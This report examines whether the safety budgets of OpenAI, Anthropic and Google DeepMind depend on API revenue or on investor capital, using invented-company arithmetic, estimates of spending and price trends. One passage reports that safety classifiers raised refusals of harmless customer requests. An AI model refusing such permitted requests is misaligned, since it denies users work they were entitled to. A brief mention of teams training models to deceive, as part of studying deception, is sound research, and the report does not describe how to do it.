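# Whether frontier AI companies' safety budgets depend on revenue or on investor capital

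## How a frontier AI company pays for its safety work

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, sells access to its models and raises money from outside investors. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, which means that it must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays its costs.

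All three companies pay staff to make AI systems safe. Some of these people test new models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. Others look for training methods that keep a model honest, or try to work out what goes on inside it. The work requires salaries and a great deal of computing, and customers do not buy it as a separate product, so each company has to fund it from whatever money it has available.

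The price of using AI models has meanwhile been falling. Software developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their own programs send it requests, and they pay an API price per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its small models, by 80%, as Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, recorded. In September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

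Some of the pressure comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. Any firm with enough computing can host such a model and sell access to it, so its price tends toward the cost of running it. That makes it hard for a company with a closed model of similar quality to charge much more. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, an analyst's newsletter, adds that open-weight models can have this effect without winning market share, since it is enough that customers could switch. For example, Woolf notes that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

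People who follow the industry can draw opposite conclusions about how open-weight models affect safety work. The revenue claim is that these models push API prices down, so the companies earn less and cut safety work along with other things. The capital claim is that safety teams are funded by investors who hope for far more capable AI, so today's prices barely matter.

### Who holds the two claims

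People imply both claims more often than they argue for them. The closest published arguments are about investment and research in general, and readers have to apply them to safety themselves.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has come closest to claiming that safety budgets depend on revenue. In a June 2026 essay, which Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that a company has only a few months after releasing a model to earn its money back, because competitors then catch up and margins shrink. He went further in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. He argued that if a free model soon matches every leading one, companies have little reason to spend billions on training the next. He said that "open-weight models deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, meaning spending on data centers and other long-lived equipment), as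 quoted in cloudmagazin (2026). Ball was discussing the pace of development, so his argument implies that safety budgets depend on revenue only if safety spending shrinks when other spending does.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar point in 2024. Meta was then giving away its Llama models, and he said that this did not harm its revenue or its "ability to invest in research" as it would for closed providers (Fortune, 2025). Here too, safety is at most part of that research.

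The argument that cheap rivals endanger safety budgets is missing from some places where one might expect it. It would clearly be useful to Anthropic, but in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the case for caution on authoritarian governments, misuse and poorly aligned models, and wrote that protecting American companies from competition had never been the goal. Scott Alexander's survey of the safety debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, weighs hacking, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI, but does not discuss AI companies' finances.

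Ball's argument drew many replies. StrictlyVC reported that the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado answered that open software can speed up innovation. That may be true of the field as a whole even if one company is left with less to spend. The blog essay *Open-source communism* addresses funding more directly. It breaks Ball's reasoning into a chain in which the companies lose their business model, then raise less capital, then do less research, and it disputes the first link. Google and Microsoft give away programming languages, the essay points out, and have no trouble paying for them because the value lies in the tools and products around the language. AI companies could likewise earn their money from products built around their models. However, Google and Microsoft pay for their languages out of other large businesses. Google DeepMind can also draw on Google's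 other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have none like them.

Even less has been written on the claim that safety budgets depend on investor capital, though its premise is common. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as raising and spending vast sums on the assumption that owning the frontier will bring a massive return. If investors fund the companies for that reason, one quarter's API prices are a small part of what they are betting on. A contributor to the discussion of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that AI companies would have less to invest in research and development if they lost the favor of the technology giants, but does not extend the argument to safety teams.

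Investors may read today's prices as evidence about future profits. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the stock-market valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI remaining "scarce, indispensable and lucrative." This is where Ball's argument has force, because Ball can accept that investors fund frontier AI and still hold that cheap open-weight models will drive them away. In that case, the capital claim would draw the wrong conclusion from a correct premise.

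### The money terms, in one invented company

Suppose a company takes in $10 billion from its customers in a year. That is its revenue. It spends $4 billion, mostly on computing, to run its models for those customers. These are its serving costs. Revenue minus serving costs leaves a gross profit of $6 billion. Gross profit as a percentage of revenue, here 60%, is the gross margin.

The company spends a further 14 on everything else, such as research, training new models, staff, offices and marketing. Of this 14, it spends 0.5 on safety. Its gross profit is only 6, so it makes an operating loss of 8, which it covers with investors' money. This 8 is the capital drawn, meaning the investors' money, borrowing and reserves that the company spends in a given year. Gross profit plus capital drawn is the spendable budget, which pays for everything except serving costs and here is 6 + 8 = 14.

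The safety budget is 0.5. It excludes safeguards that run on each customer's request, such as filters for dangerous questions, because their cost rises with use and so counts as a serving cost. The safety share is the safety budget divided by the spendable budget, 0.5 / 14, or about 3.6%.

Competition affects serving costs differently from a company's other costs. Research is a fixed cost, which the company pays once however many customers it has. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a US government report on open-weight models, compares AI models to books and television shows, which cost a lot to make and little to copy. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* uses the same distinction to explain that open-weight models are free only in the sense that users don't pay for the research, since every request still takes computing. Scientific American's *China's open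 AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A firm that hosts someone else's open-weight model can therefore survive by charging a little more than its serving costs. The developer of a closed model has to earn enough above serving costs to pay for research and safety as well, or get the difference from investors.

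Capital drawn is also different from capital raised. The invented company might raise 30 from investors this year, spend 8 and keep 22 for later, so a bad year for fundraising would not affect its budget for some time. Capital drawn can be negative, when a company spends less than its gross profit and saves the rest. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to the reported accounts in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The terms fit Google DeepMind only loosely, since Alphabet's other businesses support it financially.

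### Why pooled money has no label

The invented company receives 10 from customers and 8 from investors, pools the money, and pays bills of 18. Its books are consistent with saying that customers, investors or both paid the safety team's 0.5, and the company would act the same whichever description was right. The gross profit of 6 from customers covers the team's budget twelve times over, and the 8 from investors covers it sixteen times. An accountant might split the bill in proportion, with 0.21 from gross profit and 0.29 from capital.

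A donation restricted to safety research may not increase a company's safety budget. If the budget is 0.5 and a donor gives 0.2 for safety research only, the company can spend the gift as promised and move 0.2 of its own money from safety to training, which leaves the safety budget at 0.5.

The question of which money pays for safety must therefore be about what would change if one source shrank. If gross profit fell and investors' money stayed the same, the company might cut its safety team, cut something else instead, or ask its investors for more. People at the company and its investors would make these decisions, so evidence about how they decide can help answer the question in a way that bookkeeping cannot.

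### The formula

Write S for the safety budget, σ (the Greek letter sigma) for the safety share, B for the spendable budget, G for gross profit and K for capital drawn. Then:

S = σB, where B = G + K

For the invented company, B is 6 + 8 = 14, σ is 0.0357, and S is 0.5. The symbol Δ stands for a change in a quantity. When the changes are small,

ΔS ≈ σΔG + σΔK + BΔσ

The term σΔG is the change in safety spending that results from a change in gross profit when safety's share of the budget stays constant. At a share of 3.6%, each dollar of lost gross profit reduces safety spending by about 3.6 cents. The term σΔK is the corresponding change for capital drawn, and it has the same multiplier because a dollar from an investor buys as much as a dollar from a customer. The term BΔσ is the effect of a decision to give safety a larger or smaller share of an unchanged budget. The formula is approximate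 because it leaves out ΔσΔB, the product of the changes in share and budget, which is tiny when both changes are small.

The revenue claim is that ΔG is negative and nothing makes up for it. The capital claim is that K is large and does not depend on current prices. Its strongest version adds that K will rise to fill any gap left by falling prices. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how K changes when ΔG is negative.

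### A fall in gross profit, worked through

Suppose the invented company has to cut its prices by 30% and sells the same amount as before. Revenue falls from 10 to 7, serving costs stay at 4, and gross profit falls from 6 to 3. In practice, lower prices may bring in more customers and serving costs may fall, so gross profit may fall by less than this. The table shows safety spending at a constant share of 3.6%, depending on how much capital the company then draws.

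| Case | Gross profit | Capital drawn | Spendable budget | Safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Capital fills the whole gap | 3 | 11 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Capital fills half the gap | 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| Capital stays the same | 3 | 8 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Capital also falls, by 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.32 |

If investors or reserves supply the missing 3, the safety budget stays at 0.50. If they supply nothing extra, the spendable budget falls from 14 to 11 and the safety budget from 0.50 to 0.39. The safety budget then falls by 21% when gross profit halves, because gross profit supplied less than half of the spendable budget. The bottom row shows what to expect if Ball is right and lower prices also deter investors.

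All of these figures assume that safety's share of the budget stays constant, but it may change. To keep safety spending at 0.50 on a budget of 11, the company would have to raise the share from 3.6% to 4.5% and take the whole cut of 3 from other spending. Managers under pressure from competitors could instead lower the share.

Economic theory does not settle whether competition raises or lowers spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes profit-seeking firms that build products on an AI provider's model and bear costs when that model proves unsafe. It finds that competition among those firms generally raises investment in safety. However, the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and treats competition from open-weight models only as a possible extension. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) analyzes a race between developers. It finds that where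 safety and performance trade off sharply, subsidies that bring rivals' capabilities closer together lead them to cut corners on safety. Open-weight models also narrow gaps in capability, which gives some reason to worry that they could reduce the share of spending that goes to safety as well as the size of the safety budget.

A small change in the share of the budget that goes to safety can have a large effect on safety spending. If the invented company kept its full budget of 14 but let the safety share fall by one percentage point, from 3.6% to 2.6%, safety spending would fall by 0.14. If it lost half its gross profit and had no new capital to replace it, safety spending would fall by 0.11.

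## What safety work costs and how much the companies spend on it

The invented company spent $0.5 billion a year on safety. None of the three real companies appears to publish an equivalent figure. The most useful public number is a percentage Anthropic gave for one week of its computing. Estimates of the rest vary several-fold, depending on the number of people assumed and which activities count as safety work.

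### What the money buys

Much of the cost of safety work is researchers' pay. Safety researchers have largely the same skills as the people who make models more capable, and the same employers compete for both, so a company has to offer both groups similar salaries and shares. Safety researchers also need computing power. To study deception, for example, a team may train a model to deceive, try several ways of removing the behavior, and test each resulting model in thousands of conversations.

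Testing takes more staff time and computing as a model nears release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts the company's safety work by the stage a model has reached. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When its own staff begin to use a model, it monitors the model's behavior and tests its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). After public release, it adds protections against misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from a secure on-site workspace, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such an arrangement uses the host company's staff time and computing even if someone else pays the assessors.

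Security and legal compliance are harder to classify. Security staff protect a model's weights from theft, which is safety work in that a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But a company with no interest in safety would also guard its most valuable asset. Compliance staff report serious incidents to the authorities and write the documents that laws such as California's SB 53 require on how a large developer manages catastrophic risks.

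| Part | Main costs | Grows with | In the safety budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Staff, computing for experiments | Number of projects | Yes |
| Testing before release | Staff, computing, outside assessors | Number and ability of new models | Yes |
| Monitoring of the company's own AI agents | Computing | Internal use of AI | Yes |
| Safeguards on customers' requests | Computing | Customers' use | No, a serving cost |
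| Security | Staff, equipment | Size of the company, value of its models | In part |
| Legal compliance | Staff | Number of laws and releases | In part |

Running a filter that reads customers' requests is a serving cost, but the salaries of the people who develop it are a fixed cost and belong in the safety budget.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three measures: the share of the company's research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing. The measures are meant to track the pace of AI development, not to make budgets transparent. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that they appeared on September 17, days after Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate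 a slowdown. An agreement to slow down could rely on computing because it is one of the easier inputs for outsiders to verify.

Safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

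A single week may be unrepresentative, since one large training run could lower the safety percentage and a round of pre-release testing could raise it. Anthropic also decided for itself what to count. Safety's share of spending may also differ from its 6% share of computing, because a safety team that spends most of its time designing tests and reading results accounts for a larger share of payroll than of computing.

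Outside checks would make such figures more useful. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measures. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that every frontier company regularly report how much computing power it uses for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that auditors verify the reports.

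The 6% can be applied to the company-wide totals in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, an operating loss of $8.06 billion, and $7.33 billion spent on computing and infrastructure. Operating costs were therefore about $12.7 billion, including $5.3 billion for everything other than computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic uses it to play down how far the company would bear real costs for safety, so its statements to investors may be a poor guide to what it spends.

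The prospectus's $7.33 billion for computing covers both research and serving customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff. The two computing estimates add up to $6.8 billion, close to the prospectus figure, and 60% of that is for research. If the same split holds for the $7.33 billion, Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on computing for research and about $2.9 billion on computing for customers. Epoch AI's estimate of all expenses, $9.7 billion, is $3 billion below the prospectus's total, so its estimate for staff may be too low or may leave out pay in shares.

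If the July 2026 percentage also held in 2025, Anthropic spent about $0.26 billion on computing for safety that year, which is six percent of $4.4 billion.

Anthropic's spending on safety computing should be considerably larger in 2026 than in 2025. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, Parekh (2026) puts the company's computing costs in the second quarter at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, or $5.6 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Research may have taken a smaller share of computing costs than in 2025, because sales had grown so quickly. If research took between 40% and 60%, and safety took 6% of that, safety computing cost between $0.13 billion and $0.20 billion in the quarter, or about $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion a year. Even if safety's share of research computing stayed the same, the company's growth alone would have doubled or tripled the amount.

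### How the total depends on what is counted

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it more useful and less likely to do something its user did not want. A company can therefore report a larger safety budget if it counts all such training as safety work than if it counts only work with no commercial benefit.

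Several recent proposals try to separate computing used for safety from computing used for capabilities, because a limit on research into more capable AI would need that distinction. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count computing as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. They put misuse filters on customers' requests in a separate category from research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than miss some capabilities work, because companies would have a reason to rename their projects. They also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. This makes sense for slowing AI down but not for measuring a budget, because fifty people who use few chips still cost tens of millions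 of dollars.

The next table adds up Anthropic's safety spending in 2025 under increasingly broad definitions. It uses illustrative staff numbers of 200 people in safety research and testing and 150 in security and compliance, and assumes each person costs $1.5 million a year, including shares. The last row assumes that a filter ran on every customer request and added 24% to the computing, as an early version of Anthropic's filters did.

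| What is counted | Added, $ billion | Running total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for safety research, at 6% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Research and testing staff | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Security and compliance staff | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Filters on every request | 0.56 | 1.36 |

The total is five times larger at the bottom than at the top, though the company's activities are the same. Counting work that serves both safety and sales would raise it further, by $0.44 billion if that work made up another 10% of research computing.

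### Low and high estimates for each company

The estimates below are for 2025 and exclude the cost of filtering customers' requests. The low estimate assumes 100 people at $1 million each, roughly a core group of safety researchers and testers. The high estimate assumes 400 people at $2 million each, enough to include the engineers who build safeguards and some security and compliance staff. Both headcounts are assumptions, and the same range is used for all three companies. Each additional 100 people would add $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion.

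Anthropic reported using 6% of its research computing for safety, and the estimates for it run from 3% to 9%. The range for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is wider, at 1% to 9%, because there is no published figure for either company and they may well use a smaller share for safety than Anthropic does.

The other input is each company's research spending. Anthropic's comes to about $7.1 billion if half of its costs other than computing go to research. OpenAI's reported costs in 2025 were $34 billion. If it divided them as Anthropic did, it spent about $19 billion on research, including $12 billion on computing. That estimate may be too high, because OpenAI also has to serve ChatGPT's many free users. Google DeepMind's budget is the least certain. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts it at roughly $8 billion to $12 billion in 2025. The table uses the midpoint of $10 billion, with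 half assumed to pay for computing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, $ billion | 7.1 | 19 | 10 |
| Of which computing, $ billion | 4.4 | 12 | 5 |
| Safety staff, low to high, $ billion | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| Safety computing, low to high, $ billion | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.08 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| Safety budget, low to high, $ billion | 0.23 to 1.20 | 0.22 to 1.88 | 0.15 to 1.25 |
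| Share of research spending | 3% to 17% | 1% to 10% | 2% to 13% |

Anthropic's range is the best supported because two of its inputs come from the company. Its high estimate is still five times the low one, mostly because of the assumptions about staff. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly indicate which amounts are plausible. Because the three rows for safety rest on shared assumptions, readers cannot use them to determine which company spends the most on safety.

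A recent figure suggests that OpenAI's safety spending has risen since 2025. In August 2026 the company paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The dollar cost depends on which work OpenAI monitors. An extra 20% on all of its research computing, estimated at $12 billion in 2025, would come to $2.4 billion, which is more than the high estimate. If the monitoring covers only a tenth of that computing, it would cost $0.24 billion.

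These shares are fractions of research spending, but the safety share σ in the formula S = σB is a fraction of the whole spendable budget, which is larger. Anthropic's spendable budget in 2025 was roughly $9.8 billion, so its safety share of that budget was between 2% and 12%. The invented company's 3.6% is toward the lower end of that range.

### The proposal to spend a third

In the 2024 *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to greatly increase spending on safety and ethical use, to at least a third of their AI research budgets. OpenAI had already pledged 20% of the computing it had secured to a single safety effort.

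The proposed third of the research spending in the table would be $2.4 billion at Anthropic, $6.3 billion at OpenAI and $3.3 billion at Google DeepMind. On the high estimates, Anthropic spends about half of this amount on safety, OpenAI 30% and Google DeepMind 38%. On the low estimates, Anthropic spends about a tenth of it and the other two less than a twentieth. The shortfall is similar for computing alone, where Anthropic would have to raise the share it reported for July from 6% to 33%.

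The comparison is a little unfair to the companies because "ethical use" covers work on bias, privacy and other present harms, which the estimates mostly leave out. A company could also come much closer to a third without paying for any new research, by counting instruction-following and other training that serves both safety and other purposes. A target like this therefore means little unless someone first defines what counts toward it.

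Dean and Larsen argue that a basic system for auditing companies' reports would be open to abuse, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. An error of that size would hardly matter when checking whether a company had reached 33%, but it could account for the whole of a claimed 6%.

It is also unclear how quickly a company could spend that much more money well. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so if three companies tried to double their teams at once, some of the extra money would go to higher salaries instead of more researchers. Computing power is easier to add, but it helps only if researchers have useful experiments to run.

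### What safeguards cost on each request

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example of a safeguard that runs on customers' requests. They are AI models that screen for dangerous content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution," a list of what is and is not allowed, uses an AI model to generate many examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the main model generates it.

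The classifiers tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) added 23.7% to the computing for each request. They also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which turned away some customers with harmless questions. A 2026 version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, needs far less computing because a lightweight check screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing.

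For the invented company, a 30% price cut would double the percentage by which dropping such a filter raises gross profit. If its $4 billion of serving costs includes a filter that adds 24% to the cost of serving without it, the filter costs $0.77 billion. Dropping it would raise gross profit by 13%, from $6 billion to $6.77 billion. The price cut would lower gross profit to $3 billion but leave the filter's cost unchanged, so dropping the filter would then raise gross profit by 26%. If the filter added only 1%, dropping it would raise gross profit by 0.7% before the price cut and 1.3% after it, which is hardly worth the risk to the company's reputation.

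Lower prices may also bring in more requests. Because the filter has to screen each one, its total cost then rises while the company earns less per request. A rival that hosts an open-weight model can leave the filter out and charge less. Price competition can therefore threaten such safeguards even if investors pay for all of a company's research.

Research can make safeguards cheaper. If a filter that adds 24% to the cost of serving had run on all of Anthropic's customer traffic in 2025, it would have cost about $0.56 billion of the $2.9 billion spent on serving. A filter that adds 1% would have cost about $0.02 billion. The saving of about $0.54 billion is twice the $0.27 billion estimated for all of the company's safety computing that year. Anthropic applied its strictest filters to only some of its models, so it saved less. But savings of this kind give a company a commercial reason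 to keep paying for at least one kind of safety research when prices fall.

### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents have begun to do some safety research, which changes what the companies have to pay for. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

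The agents cost $22.50 an hour. If each researcher costs $1 million to $2 million a year, a week of work by the two researchers cost between $38,000 and $77,000. The agents got further for less than half the money. This comparison excludes the cost of the people who chose the problem, set up the trial and checked the results.

The trial had a measurable result, which suits agents that can run an experiment, check the outcome and try again. Deciding what to study is harder to automate, but there has been some progress. The Next Web reported that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

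OpenAI expects a similar change. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system could also work on safety and alignment (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

If this continues, companies will probably spend a growing part of their safety budgets on computing. Suppose a safety team of 100 people costs $150 million a year, and the company shifts half of that to AI agents. At $22.50 an hour, $75 million buys 3.3 million hours of agents' work, about as much as 1,700 people work in a year. An hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a researcher's on some tasks, but on problems with a clear score the company could do far more work for the same money, or the same work for far less. A smaller safety budget would therefore not necessarily mean less safety work.

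Customer demand can affect spending on safety computing in a way that it doesn't affect salaries, because the chips that run safety experiments can often answer customers' requests and the researchers can't. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $1.60 for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. At this rate, the estimated $0.27 billion of computing for safety could have supported about $0.4 billion of sales, if customers had wanted more and the chips had suited the work.

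Anthropic ran short of computing after products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, brought a sudden growth in users, according to Nolan. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones. In such a quarter, giving a team more chips for safety experiments would require the company either to turn customers away or to rent more computing at the higher price.

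When API prices fall, a company earns less from each hour of computing it sells, so it gives up less revenue by using that hour for safety work instead. A 30% price cut would reduce the $0.4 billion of forgone sales to about $0.3 billion. But lower prices also increase customer use, and if the company runs short of chips as a result, safety teams will have to compete harder for them.

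## How falling API prices change gross profit

A 30% price cut halved the hypothetical company's gross profit because its sales volume and serving costs stayed the same. A price cut reduces gross profit only if lower computing costs and higher sales together don't offset it.

### The arithmetic of a price cut

Suppose a company charges $10 for a unit of use, say a few million tokens, and spends $4 on computing to serve it, for a gross profit of $6 per unit. If the price halves to $5 and the serving cost stays at $4, the company earns $1 per unit and has to sell six times as much to make the same gross profit. If the serving cost halves too, it earns $3 per unit and has to sell only twice as much.

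Write p for the price and c for the serving cost per unit, with 0 for before the cut and 1 for after it. Then:

required growth in volume = (p₀ − c₀) / (p₁ − c₁)

| Price | Serving cost | Profit per unit | Volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | $6 | 1 times |
| $7 | $4 | $3 | 2 times |
| $5 | $4 | $1 | 6 times |
| $5 | $2 | $3 | 2 times |
| $5 | $1 | $4 | 1.5 times |
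| $4 | $4 | $0 | No volume is enough |

In this example, cheaper computing alone cannot make up for a 50% price cut. Even if serving cost nothing, the company would earn $5 per unit instead of $6, so it would have to sell 20% more units to make the same gross profit.

Gross profit can fall even when gross margin holds steady. If the price of a unit falls from $10 to $5 and the cost of serving it falls from $4 to $2, the gross margin stays at 60%, but the gross profit per unit falls from $6 to $3. Unless volume grows, the company has less gross profit from which to pay its safety researchers.

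The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage rise in volume when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the volume, which keeps gross profit unchanged if serving costs per unit also halve. If those costs don't fall, the company in the example needs an elasticity of about 2.6 to keep the same gross profit.

### How fast prices and costs are falling

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If both the company's price and its serving cost fell at that rate, the price would drop from $10 to $0.77 in a year and the serving cost from $4 to $0.31. The company would have to sell 13 times as much to earn the same gross profit.

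However, the 13-fold figure applies to a fixed score, which a flagship model may reach one year and a small, cheap model the next. By then the company has released a better flagship, and many customers have moved to it.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and wrote out much longer reasoning before answering. Developers therefore pay far less each year if last year's ability is enough for them, but more if they always want the best model. How a company's income changes depends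 on how many of its customers are in each group.

Until recently, companies with closed models seldom changed a model's price once it was on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. Prices fell mainly because companies released cheaper models. OpenAI departed from this practice in July 2026, when it cut the price of Luna by 80%. In the example, an 80% cut would lower the price to $2, half the serving cost. OpenAI must therefore have had a much lower serving cost relative to its old price than the company in the example, reduced that cost sharply, or accepted a loss to keep customers.

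The price customers pay for a given benchmark score can fall because models become cheaper to run or because sellers accept thinner profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two causes by looking at open-weight models, which sell for close to the cost of running them. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight models. On a mathematics test, it fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms and a further 1.4-fold to cheaper hardware, and they treat the faster fall across all models as a sign of competition.

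These rates give a rough idea of how competition affects profit per unit, assuming the company's price follows the trend for all models and its serving cost follows the trend for open-weight models. On the science figures, the price falls from $10 to $1.88 after a year and the serving cost falls from $4 to $0.87. That leaves a profit of $1.01 per unit, so volume has to grow almost sixfold to keep gross profit the same. On the mathematics figures, price and serving cost both fall to about $0.86, leaving almost no profit. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval is 5.3 to 25.9 for the 11.7-fold fall and 1.9 to 11.3 for the 4.7-fold fall, so serving costs may have fallen as fast as prices.

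Prices fell fastest for abilities that had recently been the best available. For models scoring in the highest range on the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for those in the lowest range. This fits Dean Ball's argument that a company has only a few months to earn back what it spent on a new model.

### How much more customers buy

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of use and price. It analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and was written by employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Across the models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If customers responded this weakly to a price cut, halving the price would raise volume by 3% to 5%. The company in the example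 would then lose almost half its gross profit, even if its serving cost also halved.

The real response to a price cut is probably stronger than a comparison across models suggests, because expensive models tend to be better and their quality attracts customers whom the price alone would put off. To isolate the effect of price, a researcher would have to follow the same model before and after a cut. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also describe counterexamples, in which some capable models became very cheap and developers built them into more products, gave them longer inputs and ran more attempts at each task.

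The effect of a price cut on gross profit also depends on whether one company cuts prices or all of them do. A company that acts alone can take customers from its rivals. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models shifted with their relative price and ability. If every company cuts prices, most of these gains cancel out and only new use is left. Cheap open-weight models put pressure on all the companies that sell closed models at once, so the response of the whole market is more relevant to safety budgets.

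OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how hard it is to measure that response from outside. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue rose by almost 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, after the company introduced new models, "aggressive price cuts" and more AI agents. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that OpenAI lowered the prices of its latest models to win business customers, and that demand for new models, including image models, lifted API revenue. Some of the new customers would have come for the better models even at the old prices.

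OpenAI's gross profit did not necessarily rise with its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss, excluding staff pay in shares, grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion, so costs must have grown by about $4.1 billion. Part of that increase went to serving the extra use and part to research and other costs, and the effect on gross profit depends on the split.

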